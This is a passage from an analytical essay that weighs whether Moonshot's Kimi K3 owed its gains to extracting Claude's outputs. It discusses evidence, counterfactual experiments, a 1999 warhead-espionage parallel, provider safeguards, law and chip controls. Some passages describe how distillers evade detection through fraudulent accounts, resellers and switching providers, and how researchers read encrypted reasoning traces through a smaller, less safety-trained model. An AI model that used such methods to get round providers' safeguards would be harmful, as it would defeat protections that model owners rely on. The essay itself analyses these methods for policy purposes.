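The account records were the strongest evidence against A, and by themselves lowered its probability from 30% to under 3%. B began 2.5 times as probable as C, and neither the account records nor the name changed that ratio, because each was equally likely under both explanations. Only the score on trend changed it, raising it to 7.5.

Someone who began at 10% for A, 20% for B and 70% for C would finish at about 1%, 46% and 54%. Two people can therefore see the same evidence and agree that there was extraction, but disagree about whether it mattered much.

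The most doubtful number in the table is the 0.2 for a score on trend under C. It is based on the assumption that a company that owed most of its gain to extraction would usually score above its trend. That is reasonable if the company had only recently started extracting, but not if its trend already included years of extraction, as Moonshot's may. A score on trend could then be as likely under C as under B, and changing the 0.2 to 0.6 leaves B at 71% and C at 28%.

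The multiplication also assumes that the items are independent once one knows which explanation is true. They might not be. A company might use Claude heavily as a programming assistant but never collect its outputs for training. Its accounts might look suspicious, and Claude's text would end up in its code and internal documents, where its next model could learn the name. Both items would then have the same innocent cause, so anyone who had already seen the account records should not be very surprised by the name. If the name is equally likely under all three explanations once the records are known, it drops out of the calculation and A's final probability is 3% instead of 1%.

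That is a small change, but counting one source several times can distort the result far more. The account records in the example are 16 times as likely with extraction as without it (0.8/0.05). Someone who treated the accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and the American agencies as three independent items of that strength would multiply 16 × 16 × 16 and get 4,096. If OpenAI and the agencies relied heavily on what Anthropic had told them, the correct figure might not be much above 16.

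### Contribution as a counterfactual

Contribution can be written as a difference between two scores:

contribution = score with the outputs − score without the outputs

Contributions defined in this way don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a new model scores 40 before post-training. It would reach 44 with reinforcement learning alone, 46 with Claude's worked examples alone, and 60 with both, because the examples give reinforcement learning something to build on. The total gain is 20 points. Without Claude's examples the model would lose 16 of them, or 80%. Without reinforcement learning it would lose 14, or 70%. It is therefore correct to say that Claude supplied most of the gain, and also correct to say that the developer's own reinforcement learning did.

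The judgement also depends on what the developer would have done without Claude. A company without access to it would be unlikely to skip that stage of training. Suppose it used an open model's examples instead and reached 57. Claude's outputs then contributed 3 points, or 15% of the gain, and the same model moves from C to B. This second comparison better shows what a company gained by breaking a rival's rules, because it accounts for the lawful alternatives. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best open-weight models are now good enough teachers that developers don't need Claude's or GPT's interface. If he is right, contributions measured this way should be shrinking.

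One can also measure a contribution in time. If the company would have needed three months to gain the missing 3 points through its own work, the outputs saved it three months. Competitors and governments often care more about the time saved than about the share of the gain.

### The experiment only the developer can run

To measure the contribution directly, Moonshot would have to train part of K3 again:

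1. Find every extracted output and everything made from those outputs, such as a small grader that learned from Claude's grades.
2. Go back to the last saved version of the model that had used none of this material.
3. Repeat the rest of the training with the outputs, and again with an open model's answers to the same prompts in their place.
4. Give both versions the same tests.

One run of each kind would probably not be enough, because two runs with the same recipe seldom produce the same score. If scores typically vary by 1 point from run to run, the difference between two single runs varies by about 1.4 points, so a contribution of 3 points would be only about twice the noise. Four runs of each kind would reduce the noise in the difference to 0.7 points. Moonshot could save money by using a smaller model, such as its 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, but a small student might gain more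 from a strong teacher than K3 did.

Only Moonshot has the data, the saved versions and the training recipe needed for the experiment, and it has little reason to publish the result. A large contribution from the extracted outputs would confirm the worst version of the accusation. Moonshot could report a small contribution only by admitting that it had extracted the outputs, and sceptics would then ask whether it had removed them all. If Moonshot extracted nothing, it can't run the experiment because it has nothing to remove.

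### Substitutes for the experiment

American companies are closing off access to their models, which provides a rough test. If extraction supplied much of Moonshot's progress, its later models should fall behind. On 26 November Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot was finding it harder to get training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026) took this to mean that the crackdown had begun to affect Chinese developers' progress. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) added that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was running late.

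A model could be late for many reasons. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models is a bigger problem for the test, because Moonshot would still be extracting, but from different teacher models. Earlier in the autumn, unnamed sources also said that Anthropic's new safeguards had pushed Moonshot and DeepSeek towards OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. Any slowdown would therefore reflect how much better Claude is than the next available teacher. The switching suggests that Moonshot finds other models' outputs worth having, but a company might go to this trouble for a fairly small benefit.

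Chinese developers will also soon face tighter limits on chips, which Washington announced on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The usual way to separate the effect of these limits from that of losing model access is to compare companies that lost access with similar ones that never depended on it. If the first group fell 4 points below trend and the second fell 3, the chip limits would explain about 3 points and the lost access only 1. But the second group is hard to find, because Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of extraction since February, including the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM.

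An outside audit of Moonshot's training data would be more direct. Moonshot might hand over an edited set, but an auditor could check for this by training a saved version of K3 on the batch that the logs list next and comparing the result with the next saved version. If Moonshot had left something out, the two should not match. The auditor would still have to work out who wrote each text, which would be difficult if Moonshot had another model reword Claude's answers.

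An audit could show how much of the training data came from Claude, but that share wouldn't measure how much Claude's data contributed to the improvement, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can matter more than a million redundant ones. The audit might be most useful for letting the auditor run a small version of the retraining experiment instead of relying on Moonshot's account of the result.

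Anthropic could give its logs to a neutral body without publishing them. That body could check how Anthropic attributed the accounts to Moonshot and run a stronger test on K3's public weights than outsiders can. For each prompt the suspected accounts sent, it would have the same Claude model write 19 new answers and compare them with the answer the accounts received. If K3 never trained on the received answers, it should assign the received answer the highest probability of the twenty only about one time in twenty. If the received answer ranked first much more often than that over thousands of prompts, K3 almost certainly trained on those answers or close copies of them. General contamination could not explain the result, because it would make all twenty answers more probable. A negative result would be less informative, since long reinforcement learning may have erased the difference.

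A body that held both Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data could look for matches between them. Both companies, and probably both governments, would have to trust it. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times.

### China's nuclear warheads in 1999

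American officials tried to answer a similar question in the 1990s, when China was developing smaller nuclear warheads. Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996 made some officials suspect that China was using stolen American designs. In 1995 a Chinese man approached the CIA and gave it a secret Chinese document with design information on the W-88, the warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had been directing him, but its analysts still concluded that the document contained genuine American design information.

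A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox investigated, and the public version of its report, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China*, came out in May 1999. In the overview, the committee wrote that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own", and that without them it would have been "virtually impossible" for China to build and successfully test small warheads before it gave up testing in 1996. This conclusion corresponds to C.

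The committee was more careful in the chapter on warheads, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*. It still judged that the thefts had saved China years of effort, but conceded that estimating the acceleration was "complicated because so much is unknown", including the skill of China's own designers. Its main argument was that China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, too few to develop advanced warheads alone, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. But the committee did not show how many tests a latecomer needs when it already knows that small warheads work and can read what others have published. The similar argument that K3 improved too quickly for independent research has the same weakness.

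The intelligence agencies published their own conclusions in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), a month before the Cox Report came out. They found that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's programme and had helped it avoid less promising designs. China's other sources included contact with foreign scientists, publications, leaks to the media, declassified information and its own development work, and the agencies wrote that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined." An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. In the terms used for K3, the agencies ruled out A and declined to choose between B and C.

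In December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues published *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique of the committee's report. The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky wrote that there was "no way to judge the extent" to which any new Chinese warheads would benefit from public knowledge, China's own designs or espionage. He objected that the committee had discussed only the alleged thefts. He also thought it extremely unlikely that China's design information was on a par with America's, partly because China's existing weapons were considerably less advanced. The critics acknowledged that some of the committee's justification might still be classified.

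The agencies' finding was the most defensible of the three, because the agencies had the secret evidence and still said it was inconclusive. It also received less attention than it deserved. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained in June that the assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm" over espionage.

The K3 dispute is easier to resolve than the 1999 dispute over Chinese warheads. Anyone can download K3 and examine it, which American analysts couldn't do with a Chinese warhead. Moonshot could also retrain K3 without the disputed data, whereas nobody could have rerun China's weapons programme without the stolen information. The 1999 finding that the contributions "cannot be determined" was probably permanent. Whether the same is true for K3 depends on whether Moonshot and Anthropic open their records.

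A warhead design also differs from Claude's answers because it shows how to build the weapon, while the answers don't show how to build Claude. The American designs were secret and not for sale, whereas Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people. The designs also stayed useful for much longer. China still wanted the W-88 design in 1999, when it was about thirty years old, while a company that extracts a model's answers may prefer to use a newer model within months.

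### Secrecy and interest

Much of the evidence in both disputes was secret. The Cox Report opens with a notice that the government had withheld other significant findings because of national security or criminal investigations. OpenAI gave security as its reason for not publishing the evidence behind its accusation against Moonshot in September.

When an accuser doesn't publish its evidence, its case is somewhat more likely to be weak, but how much more depends on how risky publishing would be. Suppose that accusers with strong evidence publish it only 30% of the time, because publishing would help the extractors avoid detection, and that accusers with weak evidence publish 5% of the time (both numbers are invented). An accuser with strong evidence is then 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, times as likely to withhold it as one with weak evidence, so withholding lowers the odds of a strong case by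 only about a quarter. If publishing carried no risk and 95% of accusers with strong evidence published, withholding would lower the odds by a factor of 19. Anthropic could give its logs to an auditor at much less risk than publishing them, so its failure to do that should count against it more than its failure to publish.

Moonshot's refusal to publish its training data is weak evidence of extraction, because the data would be valuable to competitors even if none of it came from Claude. Its denial is also weak evidence of innocence, because a company that had extracted Claude's answers would very probably deny it too. Moonshot's managers could also believe the denial and be mistaken, if a data vendor sold them Claude's answers without saying where they came from.

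An accuser knows a lot about whether someone took its outputs but much less about how far those outputs helped. Yet its political case depends most on the size of that contribution. The government has a stronger reason to punish extraction and keep restricting chips if Claude supplied most of the progress of Chinese models than if it supplied a tenth. Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about activity on their own accounts therefore deserve more trust than their claims about what Chinese companies gained. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, noted that OpenAI made its accusation as tensions between Washington and Beijing were rising, when officials were likely to be receptive.

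Governments are not neutral either. In April 1999, when his policy of engagement with China was under attack, President Clinton said it had helped keep the growth of China's deployed nuclear threat marginal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. In 2026, American officials who support chip controls would find an independently developed K3 awkward, because it would suggest the controls had not held China back much. Chinese officials want to show that their companies can innovate, and at Chengdu they defended distillation as a standard technique.

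Outside critics may have interests as well. Michael May, who edited the Stanford critique, had once directed the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, whose security the Cox Report had attacked. Another contributor still worked there. They also knew the subject better than most people, so their connections are a reason to check their arguments rather than dismiss them. Those arguments hold up quite well. On K3, Zvi thinks many people want to believe that Chinese open models are catching up because they favour open models or oppose AI regulation. Such people have a reason to prefer A.

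The available evidence on K3 fits B better than either extreme, although none of the main parties has much reason to argue for B. The two sides' claims can both be true of the same model. According to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, Washington holds that American models contributed significantly to narrowing the technological gap, while Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and architectures.

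## Responses to a gain made by extraction

If a rival's progress depends on another company's answers, cutting off those answers should slow the rival down. The size of the effect depends on what the rival can use instead. Let c be the part of its yearly progress that comes from the extracted outputs, and s the share of c that the next best teacher could supply. Then

progress lost per year = c × (1 − s)

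As an invented example, suppose a rival gains 12 points a year on some index, 3 of them from Claude's outputs, and another model could supply two-thirds of those 3. Without Claude's outputs, the rival would gain 1 point less a year, or about a month's progress. If 9 of the 12 points came from Claude, it would gain 3 points less, or about three months' progress. Anthropic can try to protect its own outputs, but it has little control over the share another model could supply (s), which depends on how well other companies protect theirs.

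### How providers restrict access

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they were based. It expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Within hours Zhipu was offering Claude's customers a migration kit with 20 million free tokens, so the ban helped at least one competitor. It didn't stop extraction either, since the largest campaigns Anthropic has described ran from May to July 2026. Such a ban does little against a company that uses a reseller or opens accounts in other people's names.

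According to TechInformed, Anthropic has tightened customer verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts used most. Students and small companies may find these checks harder to pass than a well-funded extractor does.

Traffic classifiers are programs that watch for coordinated requests. When they find a campaign, Anthropic closes the accounts, often within two hours of the start, as IBTimes UK reported. Speed matters because 5,000 accounts each sending 100 requests a day would collect 5 million answers in ten days but only about 42,000 in two hours. The operator can then start again with new accounts, so the number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation. It banned 11.4 million for all reasons in the first half of 2026, according to its *System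 Trust and Reporting* (2026).

Hiding the reasoning trace removes the most useful training material, but the trace is hard to hide completely. Closed developers send an encrypted copy of it to the customer's computer, which saves them computing power when the conversation continues. The Indian Express reported in August that researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions had found a way to read this copy by giving the encrypted trace from a large model to a smaller model from the same company. The smaller model could read the trace and was more likely to repeat it because it had received less safety training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

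Even if Claude's reasoning trace is perfectly hidden, a competitor can still have Claude grade its model's work or write practice problems. Hiding the trace also makes wrong answers harder for honest customers, such as programmers, to correct, because they can't see how the model reached them.

Sharing information affects s more directly than any other measure. Without it, an operator that Anthropic has banned can use the same payment cards and network addresses with another provider. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI blocked the accounts in its Moonshot case by 28 July and gave its findings to other developers, according to *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum gives the two companies a regular channel for sharing this information. The indicators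 go out of date quickly, though, since an operator can buy new cards and addresses.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that there was no "immediate silver bullet" and that Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify how much the Chinese models had gained (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Without that figure, Anthropic can't know how much its defences should slow them.

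### What Anthropic's 90–99% measures

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These are probably the same measurement, since a tenfold fall is a 90% cut and a hundredfold fall is a 99% cut. Anthropic described the evidence as early.

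Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 million reasoning tokens a day, all through accounts Anthropic had identified. After a crackdown, identified accounts collect 5 million a day and unidentified ones collect 20 million. Anthropic would measure a 95% cut, but the true cut would be 75%. Distillers have a strong incentive to look more like ordinary customers after a crackdown, so the error probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

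The practical difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut is large. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, Moonshot could still collect 2.3 million in three months after a 90% cut, but only 230,000 after a 99% cut. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, so a patient distiller might still get enough for a useful fine-tuning set at the lower end of Anthropic's range.

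The benefit also tends to fall more slowly than the amount of data, because a model usually learns the most from the first examples of a new skill. Suppose every tenfold increase above 1,000 examples adds the same amount to a model's score. A distiller with 10 million examples gets four such increases. Cutting the data by 90% removes one of them, or a quarter of the benefit, and cutting it by 99% removes half. Real training won't follow this rule exactly, but a 90% cut in data will usually reduce the rival's gain by less than 90%.

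Anthropic also claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that refers to accounts, the system flags at most 1,000 of every million innocent customers. If it refers to requests, a programmer who sends 1,000 a month could have as much as a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one false alarm each month. That might be tolerable if an alarm only withholds some reasoning, but not if it closes the account.

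Anthropic compared the system's robustness with that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. Extraction is in one way easier to guard against, because a distiller usually needs many thousands of answers, while a single answer about a weapon could do great harm if the safeguards missed it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the move between providers

In October, The Information reported, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek trained its upgraded V4.1-Flash on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*.

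Claude's new safeguards had reportedly pushed both companies towards OpenAI, whose defences sources considered looser. DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, five days after Anthropic announced the safeguards, which left very little time to collect answers from a new teacher model, train on them and test the result. The explanation therefore works only if the safeguards had been hindering distillers for some time before the announcement, which is plausible because Anthropic had already measured their effect.

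Moonshot claimed that K3.1 Pro beat Astra on one programming test, but nobody had independently confirmed this. The result wouldn't contradict the allegation, since a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it on particular tasks after reinforcement learning. OpenAI is best placed to confirm or refute the allegation because it has Astra's account records. It publicly named Moonshot over the July campaign but not over Astra, which is slight evidence against the allegation, though OpenAI may still have been investigating.

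Moonshot reportedly followed the same pattern in November, when it moved to models from Google and Meta. According to Constantin, those companies' latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes. If both reports are right, each company's defences moved part of the problem to the next company. Suppose a distiller used to collect 100 units of data, all from Claude, and now collects 5 from Claude and 80 from other models. Anthropic has cut the amount taken from Claude by 95%, but the distiller's total supply has fallen by only 15%.

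Switching to another company's model may give the extractor worse answers, or answers that suit the student model less well. It could also leave better evidence. If Kimi's developer switched to Gemini, for example, Google could test future Kimi models for Gemini's watermark. But Meta has published the weights of some of its models, and a company that downloads them can generate as much text as it likes without needing an account that could be closed.

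### Whether the restrictions have slowed anyone

The best evidence so far that the restrictions work is that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, so it probably can't explain why the model was already behind schedule.

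On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Zhipu has an obvious interest in making that claim, but if it is true, the company was still making progress of its own while extraction became harder.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects restrictions on distillation to affect post-training first, slowing the smaller releases between flagships. He told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that limits on computing power would do more damage to the pre-training of flagships. The order of events doesn't fit this very well. GLM-5.4 and K3.1 Pro, both intermediate releases, came out in October and November, while GLM-5.5 was late. K3.1 Pro would fit Chan's view if Moonshot had replaced Claude with Astra in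 time.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, but they didn't say by how much. They did estimate the effect of losing all its overseas computing power, which they expected to lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. This suggests that Moonshot worries more about chips than about losing access to Claude, as one would expect if extraction contributed only a little to its models. In its July denial, Moonshot credited K3's gains to original changes in its architecture, according to Boursorama's *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*.

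### Contracts, copyright and the courts

During the R1 dispute in 2025, the law professor Justin Hughes told VOA that breach of contract would probably be OpenAI's main argument against an extractor. But he wished OpenAI "good luck" enforcing a judgment against a Chinese company with no meaningful assets in the United States.

A contract also normally binds only those who agreed to it. If SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic may have a claim against whoever accepted its terms but not against SenseTime.

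Copyright would apply to such a buyer if it covered model outputs, but it largely doesn't. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also give policy reasons for courts not to enforce the contracts. They argue that the restrictions discourage good-faith research, limit competition, and give companies something like a copyright in material that the law leaves free. These are strong reasons to protect an academic who fine-tunes a small model on ChatGPT's answers, but much weaker reasons to protect a company that opens thousands of accounts with stolen credentials. Laws against fraud and computer misuse may cover the company's conduct whether or not the answers are copyrighted, and a model's hidden reasoning might qualify as a trade secret, since its owner takes steps to keep it from customers.

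None of these claims solves the problem of collecting from a company in Beijing. An American defendant such as xAI, which Elon Musk has admitted trained on OpenAI's outputs, would make a better test case because an American court could reach its assets.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments and agencies. Its main charge was that foreign entities based mostly in China were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the office promised to encourage information sharing between American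 developers and to help them detect extraction. The office left penalties for later discussion with the industry. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which lists warning signs, is an example of the help it promised.

In June a presidential memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026). The think tank IAPS thought the memorandum didn't go far enough. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific ways of holding extractors accountable and for a policy that links extraction to access to advanced chips.

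Congress has considered penalties for extraction in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which dates from 15 April, according to The Next Web. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, which is an early step. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

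A public list could deter companies that want foreign customers and investors, as Moonshot does. But the government would have to identify who was responsible, and resellers make that difficult. If it relied on Anthropic's attributions without checking them, it could sanction a company because of Anthropic's mistake.

Reuters and VOA reports from late November and early December on Moonshot's difficulties mention neither the sanctions nor the blacklisting that Treasury Secretary Bessent had considered in July. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List in November, so they need licences for American goods and should expect to be refused. It listed them for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not for distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The rule on overseas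 data centres also restricts chips, but it may hurt the accused companies more than any measure aimed at distillation.

### The objection that everyone distils

Nathan Lambert thinks the phrase "distillation attacks" is dangerous. In May he argued that Anthropic had conflated a technique that every AI company uses with the abuse of an interface through jailbreaks and false identities, according to the summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*. He expected the Chinese companies to continue anyway and the resulting laws to hurt Western academics and smaller developers.

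Anthropic called distillation legitimate in its February post, so Lambert's complaint is partly about the label. The complaint becomes more serious if lawmakers write the label into law. A developer might use a text-recognition model trained on GPT's outputs to clean up scanned documents, and then train a new model on those documents. A law against models "derived from" restricted outputs could cover the new model, even though its developer never sent GPT a request. The American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor have built on Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 learned from Claude, such a law could cover their models too.

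A law that targeted fraudulent accounts, stolen credentials and attempts to get round technical protections would avoid most of this. It would miss buyers of second-hand data, such as SenseTime, but leave ordinary research alone. Lambert estimates that America would need at least six months to build replacements for the open models China now supplies, so a broad law would hurt American developers even if it worked.

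Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation in August as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. He isn't neutral, because Meta benefits when other developers build on its open models. His argument is strongest for models whose owners have chosen to let others distill them, which Anthropic has not done with Claude.

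Musk told the court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If that is true, American officials can't treat training on a competitor's outputs as a uniquely Chinese offence. OpenAI would also find it easier to justify asking for government action against Moonshot if it had tried to enforce the same terms against xAI. But Musk admitted only to training on the outputs, while the case against the Chinese companies also involves thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the two cases could reasonably lead to different penalties.

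Critics also point to how the closed developers got their own data. Hughes called OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek "deeply ironic", because authors and media companies were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. OpenAI argued that such training is fair use. That makes it awkward to call training on a chatbot's answers theft, since those answers have weaker legal protection than a newspaper article. Hughes also noted reports that OpenAI had broken other platforms' terms to get data. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that it read public pages while DeepSeek broke an agreement. This objection weakens OpenAI's moral claim to protection, but a government could accept it and still act to slow Chinese AI development for security reasons.

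A crackdown might also produce stronger competitors. Kevin Xu, whom Lambert quoted, argued that Chinese companies cut off from American models would have to learn frontier techniques themselves, whereas their continued dependence would give America a short-term lead. His argument is most plausible if the companies have been using extraction in place of research they are capable of doing. K3's architecture suggests that Moonshot is capable of such research.

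### China's position

At the July talks in Chengdu, American officials warned that some distillation practices could violate intellectual-property rights. China offered to act, but only in cases of proven theft, according to Mediafax. That condition puts the burden of proof on Washington, which has so far kept most of its evidence secret. A Chinese government programme from January explicitly supports distillation for industrial uses but doesn't require companies to use American models.

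Reuters reported in November that distillation had spread well beyond Chinese university laboratories into industry, a conclusion it based on more than 300 scientific papers, patents, government documents and company materials. In a 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated and processed them with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the result. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write multilingual training data. In February 2026 university researchers and employees of the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to prepare smaller models that coordinate programming agents.

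The researchers published this work openly, which suggests that they didn't think they had anything to hide. The quantities are also tiny compared with those in the campaigns Anthropic described. One ordinary account could collect 5,000 answers in a few weeks, and a classifier that looks for thousands of coordinated accounts would not detect it. The documents therefore show that Chinese researchers commonly train on American models' outputs, but are weak evidence of systematic extraction.

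Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the day the data-centre rule took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed AI. Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, and news reports describe no agreement on distillation. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said both governments might prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade. The newspaper expected the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

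## Responses to an independent gain, and choosing when the cause is unknown

If Moonshot made K3 mainly through its own research, closing its Claude accounts will do little to slow the next Kimi model. Moonshot also won't have to wait for a stronger American model before improving its own, so it could overtake Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who forecast America's lead by assuming that Chinese companies were copying would have to revise the forecast.

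The think tank IFP has estimated how much copying matters, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* IFP put the computing power of the top American companies at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones. Going by how models have improved with computing power in the past, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth

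13 / 4 ≈ 3.3 months

and distillation is worth two doublings, or as much as having four times the computing power.

If IFP is right, the American lead should widen towards 13 months as companies close off access to their models, but it should hold steady or shrink if Chinese companies made up the 6.5 months through their own research. The evidence behind the estimate is thin because IFP drew on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which the student models were small and had complete reasoning traces. The conversion from computing power to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, treated a tenfold advantage as equal to one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

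K3 alone should not change these forecasts much, since its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay on the Chinese trend line. Cheaper research would be a better reason to revise them. Lambert now thinks Chinese companies may get more out of each dollar, and imagined a next-generation model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion. A Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. If that is the main reason for any savings, Moonshot's costs will rise as it nears the frontier, and it will be harder to pass the leaders than it was to follow them.

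### Slowing a rival that does its own research

Chip controls affect an independent rival more directly than account bans do, because the rival has to do all the computing itself. But chip controls can hold back a country without stopping any particular company. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compared AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many or supply a large market.

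Heim wrote in April 2025 that estimates of chip smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Smuggling on the scale Heim described therefore adds little to China's total computing power, but it could supply enough chips to pre-train a model like K3, which by the earlier estimate would take ten thousand H100s about 38 days. The United States would have to stop fairly small shipments to prevent a single strong model, but watching manufacturers would do more to limit how many models China can train and run.

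In July, Lambert and Brand believed that smuggling and Chinese companies' use of chips abroad had risen sharply over the previous six to nine months. Brand also mentioned LongCat, a model whose Chinese developer says it trained the model only on Chinese chips. If more companies can do that, better enforcement will matter less each year.

Washington has had reasons to hold back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, published in September, Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had avoided harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

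Another proposal would require data centres to check their customers. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports such rules worldwide, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*. He argues that if a data centre lets a company do huge training runs on the most advanced hardware, there should be a way to establish who the company is and what it is doing. The Biden administration proposed such rules in 2024, and the Trump administration has made no progress on them, according to Punto Informatico.

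These checks suit an independent gain because an operator would notice a customer pre-training a model on ten thousand chips for over a month. Fine-tuning on a week's worth of Fable's answers might take a thousand chips about two hours, which would look like any other small job. A company could still rent through a shell company or divide its work among several operators, so the checks would have to cover who owns each customer. Chan told NDTV that limiting China's remote access to chips would require some monitoring in several countries, particularly in Southeast Asia and Japan. Trump's trade war alienated many of the Southeast Asian governments whose help he would need.

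The United States can also try to help its own companies move faster, partly by using K3's architecture, which Moonshot has published for anyone to copy. America also depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. A crackdown that made such researchers leave would hurt American research more than K3 has.

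Negotiation becomes more attractive when restrictions can't hold a rival back, but the two sides disagree about whether the controls should first be lifted or tightened. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and blacklistings. In a policy paper from May, Anthropic argued that America is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it tightens the controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. If K3 shows that the controls achieve little, Washington would lose little by trading them away, but China would have less reason to offer much in return.

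### Whether K3 shows that chip controls have failed

Anthropic argued in February that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as evidence that export controls don't work. In its view, that progress depends in significant part on extraction, and large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. Anthropic therefore sees extraction as another reason for the controls, which it says limit both extraction and independent research.

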